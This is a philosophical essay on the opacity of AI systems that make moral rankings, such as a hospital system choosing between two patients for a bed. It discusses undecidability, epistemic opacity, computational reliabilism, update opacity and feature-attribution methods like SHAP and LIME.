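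The argument for moral machines runs as follows. Suppose we had a checker that could examine any program and report correctly whether its moral verdicts are all acceptable. Take any program *P* and write a new program *Q*, which first runs *P*, ignores the result, and then answers moral questions exactly as some acceptable machine would. If *P* eventually stops, *Q* gives acceptable verdicts. If *P* never stops, *Q* never answers at all, and we can count permanent silence as unacceptable. The checker's report on *Q* would therefore reveal whether *P* stops, and Turing proved that no program can do that for every *P*. So the checker can't exist. (Anyone who thinks silence is acceptable can start from a machine with unacceptable verdicts, and the argument works the other way round.)

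Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, explains that the theorem rules out a checker for all programs, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular program behaves well. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that answers "don't know" to everything will never endorse torture. Similarly, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) finds that under certain assumptions no general method can reverse-engineer neural circuits, though reverse engineering succeeds for some standard systems.

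Fox also shows that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties that depend on *how* a program computes, including how long it takes. He doubts that anyone would think ChatGPT as intelligent if it needed a year for each reply. Since speed seems to be part of intelligence, he argues, Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to conclude from the theorem in 2021 that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. Moral competence plausibly depends on speed too, because advice about which of two patients should get an intensive-care bed is useless after both have died. Properties outside the theorem's scope aren't necessarily decidable, however, and Fox proves that some aren't.

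Whether a network like Delphi ever approves of torture is decidable, because the network has finitely many possible inputs and always stops. If it reads at most 100 word fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000, someone could in principle try every input. But there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ inputs, far too many to try in practice, so the obstacle is complexity rather than undecidability. Undecidability would matter more for a system that writes and runs its own programs with no fixed limit on time or memory.

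These complexity results don't affect verdicts the system has already given. The hospital knows how the system ranks Ana and Ben because it has run the system. It can't have a proof that covers every future pair of patients, but the doctor's warrant requires only adequate grounds, which a good record on similar cases may provide.

### What complexity hides from Ana's family

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in computer systems. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a system follows. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the data and machine used.

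The transplant service has the first two kinds, since the method is in textbooks and a programmer can read the code. It lacks the third in practice because the run is too long to follow, as mathematicians also find with computer proofs. The prices make up for this, because if a bug or a faulty chip had produced an inferior assignment, no set of prices could pass the clerk's check.

The hospital's ranking system is a different case. Its code is probably short, because most of it only multiplies and adds, and the engineers could record every multiplication in the run that put Ben first. But they lack the functional transparency that matters to a doctor, because they don't know which facts about a patient the network weighs, or how heavily. Searching for circuits is an attempt to find this out, but the search may be very long, and it may end in a set of neurons that doesn't match anything a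 doctor would call a consideration.

Complexity alone removes none of the four properties if the hospital can state and defend its standard and check the result against it without retracing the computation. Suppose the rule gives the bed to the patient with the better chance of survival or, if the chances are equal, to whoever has waited longer. A program might take a billion steps to apply this rule to a whole region's beds, but the doctor can still compare two percentages and two dates and tell Ana's family what she found. The ranking has support if the rule is good and the percentages are right. It has a basis because the program chose Ben for meeting the rule.

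The learned system has no stated rule to check its ranking against. This doesn't change Ben's claim to the bed or the factors that determined the ranking. But the doctor can't justify trusting the ranking by quickly checking it, so she has to rely on the system's record or read the files herself. And if recovering the grounds for the ranking would take more computation than is feasible, nobody can give those grounds to the family.

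But the family's question may be much narrower than those in the theorems. If they suspect that postcodes decided the matter, and the region has 60 of them, the engineers can run the system on all 3,600 combinations of postcodes for the two patients, keeping the rest of both records fixed. This takes a few minutes. If Ben comes first every time, his postcode is not why he got the bed, given the rest of the two records. The result applies only to this case, but the engineers can repeat the test for other families.

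## Epistemic opacity in the philosophy of simulation

A doctor who can't check a ranking herself has to rely on the system's record. Climate scientists have been in much the same position for decades, because nobody can check a long computer simulation by hand. Philosophers of science have argued for over twenty years about the nature of this inability and whether scientists may still believe the results. Many think they may, if the simulation is reliable. A hospital can say the same of its ranking system only if someone can show that a moral verdict is right.

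### Humphreys's two definitions

A simulation traces how something changes by solving the equations that describe it, one time step after another. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) uses the example of HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office. It joins a model of the atmosphere to a model of the ocean, and the two exchange results once per simulated day. HadCM3 predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. With a time step of half an hour, those 110 years take almost two million steps, and each step involves calculations for places all over the globe.

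Humphreys (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

Someone who joins the climate team knows neither the equations nor the program on her first day, so the simulation is opaque to her in the first sense. After a year she knows both, and much of the opacity is gone. But she will never know the result of every addition in a run. Humphreys held that "no human can examine and justify every element of the computational processes" behind a simulation, which makes it essentially opaque to all of us.

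He attributed the problem to speed. In a 2004 passage quoted in Durán (2025), *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, he granted that a computation would be transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. But scientists can't do without the speed, so he concluded that they must stop insisting on transparency.

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adapts the idea to people who have to make decisions. He describes "Humphreys opacity" as the responsible person's inability to follow the steps from input to output in time, whether the cause is physical limits or a judgment about costs. This definition fits the doctor on duty, who must decide tonight and gains nothing from a check that would take a year.

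### Steps that nobody can survey

Humphreys did not say exactly what the relevant elements of a process are. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, treat a simulation as an argument that leads to the result, and propose that the relevant elements are the steps of a justification. A process is then opaque to a person if she "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of that justification.

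A person may lack access to a computation's intermediate results because the computer discards them too quickly for anyone to see. Even with access to every result, the person may be unable to survey them because there are too many to check against the rules. A justification is *surveyable* if it is finite and a person can check it in a finite time, and how much time is too much depends on the person. Durán and Formanek give the example of someone who knows the hardware thoroughly and writes a machine-code program that prints "hello world". The run is not opaque to her because she can justify every step.

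They also have to say what "impossible" means in the definition of essential opacity. If it meant logically impossible, few processes would qualify, because a person could without contradiction live for a billion years and check everything. Durán and Formanek read it as impossible for human beings with finite time, space and mental powers. Humphreys took a similar view, and wrote in 2011 that people cannot have unlimited memory and speed, even in principle, any more than they can see atoms.

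The idea of surveying comes from a dispute in mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They used a computer to show that each of more than 1,000 configurations had a required property. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that their proof was not surveyable, because mathematicians could not check it by hand. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the configurations, with a computer's help.

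The clerk at the transplant service avoids this dispute because the prices give her a short proof she can check without a machine. Nobody has such a proof for a climate simulation or for the run that put Ben ahead of Ana.

### Knowing every step without understanding the result

Beisbart thinks "relevant elements" is too vague to settle whether any simulation is opaque. If we divide a climate run into a few large pieces, such as the state of the world at the end of each decade, the pieces are plainly relevant, but scientists can know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, since scientists rely on instruments without knowing every detail of how they work. Durán and Formanek's version avoids this dilemma because nobody can check the run by hand, however we divide it. But Beisbart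 objects that their version only restates a familiar difficulty, which programmers deal with by testing a program on problems whose answers they already know.

He also argues that a person could survey every step and still not understand the result. He imagines a scientist, Susan, who has checked every calculation in a simulation. She knows that a variable was above 1 at a certain step, and that one step earlier it was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. She may not see that the earlier values are the *reason* for the later one, or be able to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. Similarly, anyone can learn the rules of Conway's Game of Life, which switch squares on a grid on and off, but it is very hard to understand how a particular pattern came about.

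Beisbart therefore starts from the ordinary sense of opacity and treats it as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. He defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists, having set it up, find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. *Knowing* why the sea rises by 0.44 metres in HadCM3 is not too hard. A scientist needs the starting conditions, the model's equations and good evidence that the program solves them. *Understanding* why also requires abilities like those Hills asks of people with moral understanding, such as drawing the right conclusion about a slightly different case. Without running the model again, which takes a lot of computing time, scientists can't work out how the rise would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what change would have produced 0.32 metres instead.

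Unlike climate scientists, the engineers of the hospital's ranking system can easily find out what would have happened if a record had been different, because they can change it and rerun the network in a fraction of a second. But climate scientists can explain a result in terms of the equations they wrote for the ocean and the atmosphere, and the engineers have no such explanation. Nobody wrote the ranking system's weights, and nobody can say which claim about lungs or waiting times, if any, a given weight expresses, so a person who checked the whole run would be checking an argument whose premises nobody asserts.

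### Bad engineering, degrees, and opacity without a person to blame

Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek quote, thinks that simulations are opaque because modellers have not adopted sound software engineering, and that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque". If a program consists of well-separated modules, people can find and correct its errors. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also produces opacity, since programmers deliberately hide the details of one part of a program from those who work on another.

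Newman's diagnosis may fit some parts of the system a hospital buys. If nobody can tell which version of Ana's records the system read, someone has done a poor job. But the diagnosis doesn't fit the model's weights, because no engineer divided them into modules, and tidier code around them would not make them easier to interpret.

San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024), objects to treating opacity as something a process either has or lacks. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and people can sometimes make it less opaque. His example is a swinging pendulum, which obeys the equation

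d²θ/dt² + (*g*/*L*) sin θ = 0,

where θ is the angle from the vertical, *L* the length of the pendulum and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The standard methods don't solve this equation, so a computer has to approximate the solution numerically. But a physicist knows that sin θ is very close to θ when the angle is small. If she replaces one with the other, the solution fits on one line:

θ(*t*) = θ₀ cos(√(*g*/*L*) *t*),

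where θ₀ is the angle at which the pendulum starts. At 10 degrees the replacement is wrong by about half a per cent, and at 90 degrees by 57 per cent. For small swings, then, the physicist's knowledge has turned an opaque process into one that people can follow. San Pedro allows that it may only have moved the opacity from the computer to the expert, whose own knowledge may be hard for others to inspect.

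A hospital could do something similar by replacing its network with a short rule about survival and waiting time. The doctor could understand every ranking, but the rule might match the committee's judgment only in simple cases, and she would have to trust whoever decided that Ana's case was simple.

Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning would remain even if nobody lacked skill, followed bad practice or had a limited mind. He thinks the usual accounts are mistaken in attributing opacity to these human limits. A memory fault that alters a number during a run of which no log survives seems to be an example. More training or a better mind would not help anyone find the fault afterwards, because the information no longer exists. If this happened while the system was comparing Ana with Ben, the hospital could rerun the comparison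 and notice a different result, but nobody could reconstruct what went wrong the first time.

### Justified without being followed

If people were justified in believing only what they can survey, they would be justified in believing hardly any result of a large simulation. Durán and Formanek compare this worry with one about mathematics. Nobody can inspect every whole number, yet mathematicians prove statements about all of them by methods such as induction. To justify belief in the results of simulations, Durán and Formanek turn to *reliabilism*.

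Durán and Formanek base *computational reliabilism* on the work of Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 1979 that a person's belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, whether or not she can follow the process. Goldman illustrated the value of reliability with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine made today's by luck. In computational reliabilism, the belief is about a simulation's results and the reliable process is the simulation.

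Durán and Formanek hold that a person need not follow a simulation, but if she thinks a particular way of checking it is reliable, she has to give reasons. Goldman does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable, so he would have to count even a new user of the infallible moral app as justified, although she has no warrant. Durán and Formanek's view is closer to warrant. But the reasons they ask for may depend on other methods that also need support, and they admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

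They name four sources of reasons for thinking a simulation reliable:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification shows that the program solves the model's equations correctly. Validation shows that the model matches the world, usually by comparing its results with measurements.
- *Robustness.* Scientists build models with different structures and see whether they agree. For example, one team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which tracked individuals while the other tracked whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although one put the share of people affected 5 to 10 per cent higher.
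- *A history of successes and failures.* Techniques that have worked before bring some credit to a new program that uses them.
- *Expert knowledge.* Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether a result falls in a believable range.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation the strongest source of a simulation's reliability and expert knowledge, on its own, the weakest. But they note that climate science relies heavily on experts because data for validation are scarce.

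### From simulations to machine learning

Durán extends the account to other algorithms in *Beyond transparency: computational reliabilism as an externalist epistemology of algorithms* (2025). He contrasts supporters of transparency, who justify belief in an output by looking inside the algorithm for what produced it, with computational reliabilists, who look outside the algorithm for signs of reliability. Durán calls these signs reliability indicators and sorts them into three types, which are technical performance, such as accuracy on test data; the use of established scientific concepts and expertise in building the algorithm; and how the results fare in scientific debate and further testing.

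Durán's best example shows why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort over 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of performance. Durán reads this as the share of photographs it classified correctly, but it is the chance that the network rates a random photograph labelled "criminal" as more likely to be criminal than a random one labelled "non-criminal". The result is impressive on either reading. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had not simply memorised the photographs.

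Durán nevertheless denies that the network could justify the belief that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws, circumstances and how people interpret them, and Wu and Zhang built nothing about these into the network. He adds that studying the parts of the network that gave the high score would not have helped them, because it would only have shown again how the network produced its answers.

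Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, asks whether people can judge an algorithm's reliability without considering its internal features. One of Durán's own examples suggests that they often can't. He says that a microscope is reliable partly because its makers used the laws of optics to build it, and those laws describe what happens inside the instrument. The hospital has no comparable theory of why its network should rank patients well, so more of its grounds for judging the network reliable have to come from outside the network.

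### Can anyone validate a moral verdict?

Verifying the ranking system is comparatively easy, because the engineers can confirm that the program uses the weights from training and reads the right patients' records. Validating it is harder. Climate scientists can simulate the past and compare the result with tide-gauge readings, which do not depend on the model, but the hospital can check a ranking only against the ethics committee's decisions, from which the system learned. Matching those decisions does not show that they were right, and the same is true of Wu and Zhang's labels.

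The hospital can validate part of a ranking by following patients. If the system gives patients like Ben an 80 per cent chance of surviving with a bed, the hospital can check whether about 80 in 100 of those who get one survive. It will learn less about patients whom the system ranks low, since few of them get a bed. But following patients can't show how large a gain in the chance of survival should outweigh a given amount of extra waiting.

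A defender of the system can reply that some moral questions do have agreed answers. Nearly everyone thinks a hospital should not choose patients by surname or sell its last bed to the highest bidder. The engineers could collect several hundred such cases, including some unlike anything in the training data, and test the system on them. This would give them a measure of the right answer that does not come from the ethics committee, and there would be much less reason to trust a system that failed.

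Passing a test on clear cases is weaker evidence, because nobody needs a machine for those. Durán and Formanek cite an account on which validation includes extending a model from the conditions of the test to those of its intended use. An engineer who checks a thermometer in ice and in boiling water can trust it at 40 degrees because she knows how the liquid expands in between. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that a network that rejects bribery will also correctly weigh a 20-point difference in survival against six hours' waiting. The test gives the doctor reason to think the system will not do the monstrous things it was tested for, but rather little reason to trust its verdict on Ana and Ben.

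The second reply appeals to what Rawls called considered judgments, the moral judgments that people make confidently and calmly, with the relevant facts in view and nothing to gain. Rawls thought that people should adjust these judgments and their general principles to each other until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. On this approach, the hospital could ask whether the system's rankings fit the judgments and principles that people hold after careful reflection, and it would not need a moral fact to play the part of the tide gauge. Durán's third type of indicator is similar, because it includes checking whether an output is consistent with a larger body of accepted knowledge.

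This extends beyond the clear cases, since principles can bear on hard ones. If people accept on reflection that a patient's address is irrelevant and that a much better chance of survival matters a great deal, then a ranking that follows both principles has some support. But judgments can fit together and still be wrong. Many slaveholders had consistent moral views, and a machine that matched them perfectly would have reliably reproduced their mistakes. Considered judgments also don't settle every question, since two thoughtful people may agree on every principle but weigh survival against waiting differently, and both weightings will then fit those principles.

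Computational reliabilism can accommodate this limit because it does not have to be about truth in the strongest sense. Durán and Formanek allow the belief to be that the results are valid given what researchers already accept. The doctor could have good grounds for claiming that the ranking fits the values her community holds on reflection, and she can honestly tell Ana's family so. Whether this also justifies the claim that Ben *ought* to have the bed depends on how far one trusts those values, which testing the machine cannot settle.

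### Robustness, track records and experts

Engineers can test robustness without knowing the right answer. The ranking should not depend on whether the doctor entered Ana's file first, whoever ought to have the bed. The hospital can swap the order, reword the notes and change a blood-pressure reading by a trivial amount, and see whether Ben still comes first. Delphi's verdicts on practising the drums around noon failed a test of this kind. The hospital can also train several networks with different structures. This is closer to what Durán and Formanek mean by robustness, since they want the models to differ in more than their settings.

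Agreement between the networks is less informative than agreement between the two epidemic simulations. If every network learned from the same committee, they may agree because they picked up the same bias. To get independent evidence, the hospital would need networks trained on the decisions of different committees, preferably ones with different outlooks. If those networks all put Ben first, the doctor has learned something about the case, but she would have learned about as much by asking the committees.

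To establish a history of success, someone must judge the past results. Anyone who drinks the coffee can judge an espresso machine, but it is unclear who can judge last year's patient rankings. If the hospital counts every ranking its doctors accepted as a success, the success rate will be high whenever doctors defer to the system. If it counts complaints, it will miss families who did not know a system was involved. Durán and Formanek also warn that a method with a good history in one field can be a source of error in another, so the success of neural networks at recognising tumours is little evidence that they can rank patients well.

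Failures are easier to recognise, and Humphreys later raised an objection to reliabilism that is especially relevant to them. He argued that a single error can be serious enough that people should stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if its success rate hardly changes. Durán's example is a program that almost always identifies the right suspect but once names an innocent person. Delphi's approval of genocide that "creates jobs" is an obvious example for a moral system. One such answer among many thousands barely changes the score, but few people would trust a human adviser who gave it.

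Durán replies that the error may be bad luck, which can be tested by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same outrageous result comes back, the fault is probably systematic, and something in the case for the algorithm's reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. He mentions a program that wrongly flagged a woman for misusing drugs because it listed her pets' prescriptions under her name, and nobody had asked whether it could tell her prescriptions from theirs.

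A deterministic network gives the same verdict on the same case every time, so by this test its moral errors will nearly always be systematic. This helps engineers, who can look for the missing check. But the procedure starts only when someone notices that an output is outrageous, and Durán assumes that the relevant community can do so. Anyone can see that approving of genocide is wrong, but if a system regularly gives patients' waiting time slightly too little weight, some may die without anyone finding an output outrageous.

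The fourth source is experts. Durán and Formanek follow the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who hold that people acquire expertise by taking part in the practices of an expert group. That works for the medical part of a ranking, since intensive-care doctors form such a group and can judge whether an estimate of Ben's chances is believable. Whether there is a similar group for moral questions is disputed. Moral philosophers know the arguments well and notice inconsistencies that others miss, but they disagree about which patients should have priority, and it is doubtful that their training makes their verdicts correct more often.

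The four sources support one another best when they are independent, as when measurements confirm what experts expected. A hospital will probably use its ethics committee as the expert, which makes independence harder to achieve than it is for a climate team. If the committee supplied the training data, scores the results and approves the system's assumptions, then validation, track record and expert opinion amount to a single source.

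### When the doctor and the system disagree

Suppose the doctor reads both files and concludes that Ana should have the bed, but the system ranks Ben first. Computational reliabilism seems to imply that we should follow whichever of them is more reliable. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, thinks that this often doesn't resolve the disagreement, because nobody knows which is more reliable. He adds that critics have usually found claims that machines outperform human experts exaggerated or misleading.

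The answer can also change with the group of patients considered. Suppose the system predicts survival correctly for 90 per cent of all patients and the doctor for 85 per cent, but for patients over 80 the system is right 70 per cent of the time and the doctor 80. Ana, who is 83, belongs to both groups. The doctor could use the narrower one, but Ana also has kidney disease and lives locally, and the comparison may come out differently among patients who share each of these traits. Hatherley argues that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one level of comparison to the others. Very narrow groups also contain too few patients to give a reliable figure.

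So the doctor can use reliability to decide whom to follow only if there is an agreed measure of being right, one party does clearly better on it, and the result holds for every group relevant to the patient. A survival estimate can meet these conditions, but there is seldom an agreed measure of being right about who *ought* to have the bed.

In his chapter, Durán adds that an algorithm may be reliable only where it was developed. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its results came close to local doctors' best judgment. A system that has learned to rank patients is likely to transfer even less well, because the population changes from one hospital to the next, and the priorities that the community accepts may change too.

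### An update can make the record out of date

A track record applies to a particular version of a system, and versions change. Hatherley explains that machine-learning systems tend to perform worse when new cases stop resembling their training data. This can happen when a hospital installs new record-keeping software, richer patients move into the area, or a celebrity's illness brings in many people worried about the same condition. Engineers respond by retraining the system on newer data, occasionally or continuously, which can have large and unexpected effects. New data sometimes lower a system's overall accuracy, and even changing the order of the training examples can produce a substantially different model.

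Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. In his example, a doctor enters a patient's details and gets one diagnosis. After an update, she enters the details of a second patient, identical in every relevant respect, and gets a different one. If two hospitals update their copies separately, she may get both diagnoses on the same day. The newer version's diagnosis is not necessarily the correct one.

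Users also lose what they had learned from experience about when to trust the old version. Hatherley cites 2019 research in which updates upset these expectations and the joint performance of people and machines fell sharply before recovering. He considers several remedies, including reports that track a system's changes and updates designed to be compatible with what users expect, but finds limitations or risks in each.

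Moral verdicts make the problem worse in two ways. A later test may show which version's diagnosis was right, but there is no such test for the ranking of Ana and Ben. An update can also change the hospital's priorities without anyone deciding to change them. If retraining leads the system to give less weight to waiting time, some patients who would have had a bed in March will not get one in April.

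The hospital can reduce this risk without understanding the weights by keeping every old version, running each new one on the same few hundred past cases before using it, and asking the committee to review every pair whose order has changed. The committee may approve some reversals and reject others, and its reasons will be on record. If the hospital doesn't do this, Ana's family may discover that the version in use a month earlier would have put her first. The hospital could show that the newer version agrees with the committee slightly more often, but it could not explain why Ana's place had changed.

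## Not knowing what a verdict rested on

If an update moves Ana from first place to second, her family will want to know which facts about her now count for less. The hospital may be unable to tell them even if the firm discloses everything, the engineers are well trained and the computation is short enough to check. The ranking then has *hidden grounds*, meaning nobody can tell which features of the case it depended on, or whether those features matter morally. Secrecy is different because somebody knows the grounds but won't disclose them. A long computation is also different. The transplant service's program takes 125,000 steps, but everyone knows it maximises the total of the scores.

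The definition covers two kinds of ignorance. A verdict has *unknown drivers* when nobody can tell which features made the difference, as when the hospital can't say whether Ben came first because of his lungs or his postcode. It has *unknown relevance* when people know which features made the difference but not whether they matter morally. Suppose the engineers find that Ben came first because he had kept more of his past appointments. That might be a sign that he will follow his treatment, or only that he owns a car. Engineers can often discover unknown drivers by experimenting on the system, but these experiments can't show whether a driver is morally relevant.

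### Two models that both rank Ben first

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 past cases in which an uninsured patient and a privately insured one needed the same bed, and the ethics committee always chose the patient with the better prognosis. In 960 cases that was the insured patient, perhaps because people without insurance put off seeing a doctor and arrive sicker. In the other 40 it was the uninsured patient.

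Suppose one model has learned to rank patients by prognosis and another by insurance. The prognosis model matches the committee's decision 1,000 times and the insurance model 960 times. Both rank Ben above Ana, because he has the better prognosis and only he is insured. His claim to the bed is equally strong whichever model the hospital uses. But the insurance model's ranking has no good basis, since it would have put him first even if he had been less likely to survive than Ana.

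A score of 96 per cent would not make anyone suspicious. A small test might not distinguish the models, because they disagree only on the 40 cases. If engineers test them on 20 cases drawn at random, there is about a 44 per cent chance (0.96²⁰) that none of the 40 turns up and both models score 20 out of 20. With 100 test cases, the chance falls below 2 per cent.

A hospital that chooses by test score can also pick the wrong model. A model that follows prognosis but misreads it at random in 50 of the 1,000 cases would match the committee 950 times, so it would score lower than the insurance model, which makes only 40 mistakes. But the first model's mistakes could affect any patient, whereas each of the insurance model's mistakes takes a bed from an uninsured patient who should have had it. The insurance model is wrong in every case where an uninsured patient has the better prognosis.

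The difference becomes clear at a hospital where prognosis and insurance agree in only 600 of 1,000 cases. If the committee there also follows prognosis, the prognosis model matches its decisions 1,000 times and the insurance model 600 times, not much better than the 500 expected from tossing a coin. The clumsy model should still match about 950. So if a doctor doesn't know what a model's verdicts rest on, her justification for relying on it depends on a correlation that she may not know about and that can disappear when the patients change.

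### Why the engineers can't simply look

Real networks are seldom as tidy as these models. Burrell traced the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between optimisation over a great many variables and the way people reason and give things meaning. In one of her examples, a network reads handwritten digits. A person might explain that they recognise an 8 by its two closed loops, but the network does not divide the task into steps like finding a loop or a horizontal bar.

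The same can happen with patients. Training adjusts the network to reduce its penalty for disagreeing with the committee, and nothing in that penalty encourages it to use a doctor's concepts. Part of the network may respond to a mixture of low blood oxygen, long medical notes and a weekday admission, because that mixture helps predict the committee's choices. The mixture has no name, and it may be pointless to ask whether it stands for prognosis or for insurance.

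The engineers can still learn something without reading the weights. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen 2022) defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. On the paper's account of causation, one thing explains another, roughly, if the second changes when we change the first and leave other causes alone. If a job applicant would have been hired with better references and an otherwise identical application, his poor references explain the rejection, even if the program's code never mentions references. Similarly, the hospital can swap Ana's and Ben's insurance entries, leave the rest of their records alone and run the system again. The insurance model will now put Ana first, but the prognosis model won't.

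But this test can miss a network's reliance on insurance status. If the records also list the patients' employers and addresses, the network can infer insurance status from them, and swapping the insurance entry may then change nothing. Deleting the entry from every record would fail for the same reason. Muralidharan and Savulescu note that lending data rich enough to be useful often reveals an applicant's race even when no column records it.

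Several features may also favour the same patient. Suppose a network ranks first whichever of two patients is ahead on at least two of three features: prognosis, insurance and length of medical record. Ben is ahead on all three. Swapping the two patients' values on any one feature leaves him first, so testing the features one at a time suggests that none mattered.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu 2026) discusses two popular programs meant to measure how much each feature contributed to a verdict. One of them, SHAP, borrows a method for dividing a shared bill. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob share a 20-dollar taxi ride. If Alice calls the taxi, it costs 10 dollars and Bob's joining adds 10. If Bob calls it, it costs 15 and Alice's joining adds 5. Alice's fair share is the average of what she adds in the two cases, (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50 dollars, and Bob's is 12.50. SHAP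 treats the features as the passengers and the verdict as the fare. In the network with three counts, the verdict turns to Ben when the second feature joins, whichever feature that is. Each feature joins second in a third of the possible orders, so SHAP would credit insurance with a third of the verdict, although swapping the insurance entries changes nothing. Both the SHAP result and the swap result are correct, but Ana's family could reasonably feel that neither answers their question.

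The other program, LIME, fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour near one case. Babic and colleagues object that a straight line can touch a curve at a point but can't follow it everywhere, so the formula that fits Steve's refused loan won't fit Stacey's. They regard both programs as producing rationalisations after the fact, which is a little harsh on LIME. If its formula is accurate near Steve's case, he can use it to find which small change would get him the loan, and that may be all he wants. But he can't use it to find out whether the bank holds Stacey to the same standard.

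### Knowing the feature but not whether it matters

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish *inscrutable* models from *nonintuitive* ones. People can't understand an inscrutable model even when they can inspect it. With a nonintuitive model, they can see which factors go with which results but can't make sense of why those factors should matter. Explaining the model's rules solves only the problem of inscrutability. Selbst and Barocas also warn against using intuition as the test, since sound relationships can seem odd and unfair ones can seem natural. They recommend asking developers to document why they built the model as they did.

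*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives the example of an algorithm that diagnoses a disease partly from a nonintuitive factor, a very specific eye colour. A doctor could not tell at once whether this was a good reason for the diagnosis, but researchers could check whether people with that eye colour get the disease more often. If they did, medicine would gain a new indicator.

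Ben's record of kept appointments is only partly like this. Researchers can count how many patients who keep their appointments survive, but the count won't show whether the hospital may hold missed appointments against Ana, who works nights. A moral argument might show that, and it could support either answer.

A vague description of a driver can also hide whether the driver matters. Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, imagines asking why YouTube recommended a conspiracy video. "Because it resembles what you watched before" sounds harmless. A more detailed answer might be that people who watch conspiracy videos are more likely to binge, which sounds like exploitation. Likewise, "Ben has better prospects of recovery" might turn out to mean that he has a wife at home to nurse him. Some people would think it fair to consider this, since it affects whether he lives, and others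 would think it unfair to patients who live alone. They can't debate this until someone describes the driver in enough detail.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan describes a related problem in science that she calls *link uncertainty*, which is having too little evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about. She argues that link uncertainty, more than the model's complexity, prevents people from using a model to understand the world. Doctors can learn from an opaque network that classifies photographs of moles because they already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with whether it is cancerous. Another network was supposed to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. There was little independent evidence for such a connection, so the network's accuracy did not show whether it was responding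 to facial features or to something like grooming.

A moral verdict depends on two inferences. The first is from the entries in a record to facts about the patient, such as her chance of survival, and doctors can support it with evidence. The second is from those facts to what the hospital ought to do, and only moral argument can support it. For prognosis, both inferences are fairly strong. Insurance is also a clear case, since hardly anyone thinks that having it gives a patient a better claim to a bed. Features like kept appointments, or the combination of blood oxygen, long notes and weekday admission, are harder because people may not even know what a moral argument would have to be about.

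### Does the hospital owe Ana consideration?

David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2025) that a decision-maker who relies on an opaque system in a high-stakes decision, such as whether to grant a loan or parole, may wrong the person she decides about. On their view, she owes that person *duties of consideration*, which are partly about what she has grounds to believe and partly about how she acts. A hospital might be able to justify using a model on its patients in general, the kind of justification Huang and Grote discuss, and still not have given Ana the consideration it owes her.

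The argument can be laid out like this:

1. Anyone who makes a high-stakes decision about a person owes it to her to decide on the basis of features of her case that bear on the decision, and to have good grounds for thinking that they do.
2. Anyone who simply follows a system with hidden grounds lacks good grounds for thinking that the decision rests on such features.
3. So anyone who makes a high-stakes decision by simply following such a system fails in a duty to the person concerned.
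4. That failure is a weighty reason against making the decision in this way.

The earlier coin-toss case supports premise 1. Ana's family could complain that nobody looked at her case, and "the coin happened to pick the patient with the better chance" would be a poor reply. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) gives another reason to accept the premise in medicine, namely that opacity makes it hard to find the value judgments in a treatment decision and check them against the patient's own values.

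But there are exceptions. Babic and colleagues think that distributing scarce vaccines at random could be justifiable in an emergency, although a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate organs. A lottery gives nobody individual consideration. A defender of premise 1 can reply that officials who hold a lottery have already considered everyone's claims and judged them equal, or have no time to compare them. So the duty seems to hold unless there is a good reason not to compare people, and a hospital with one bed and two patients' files has no such reason.

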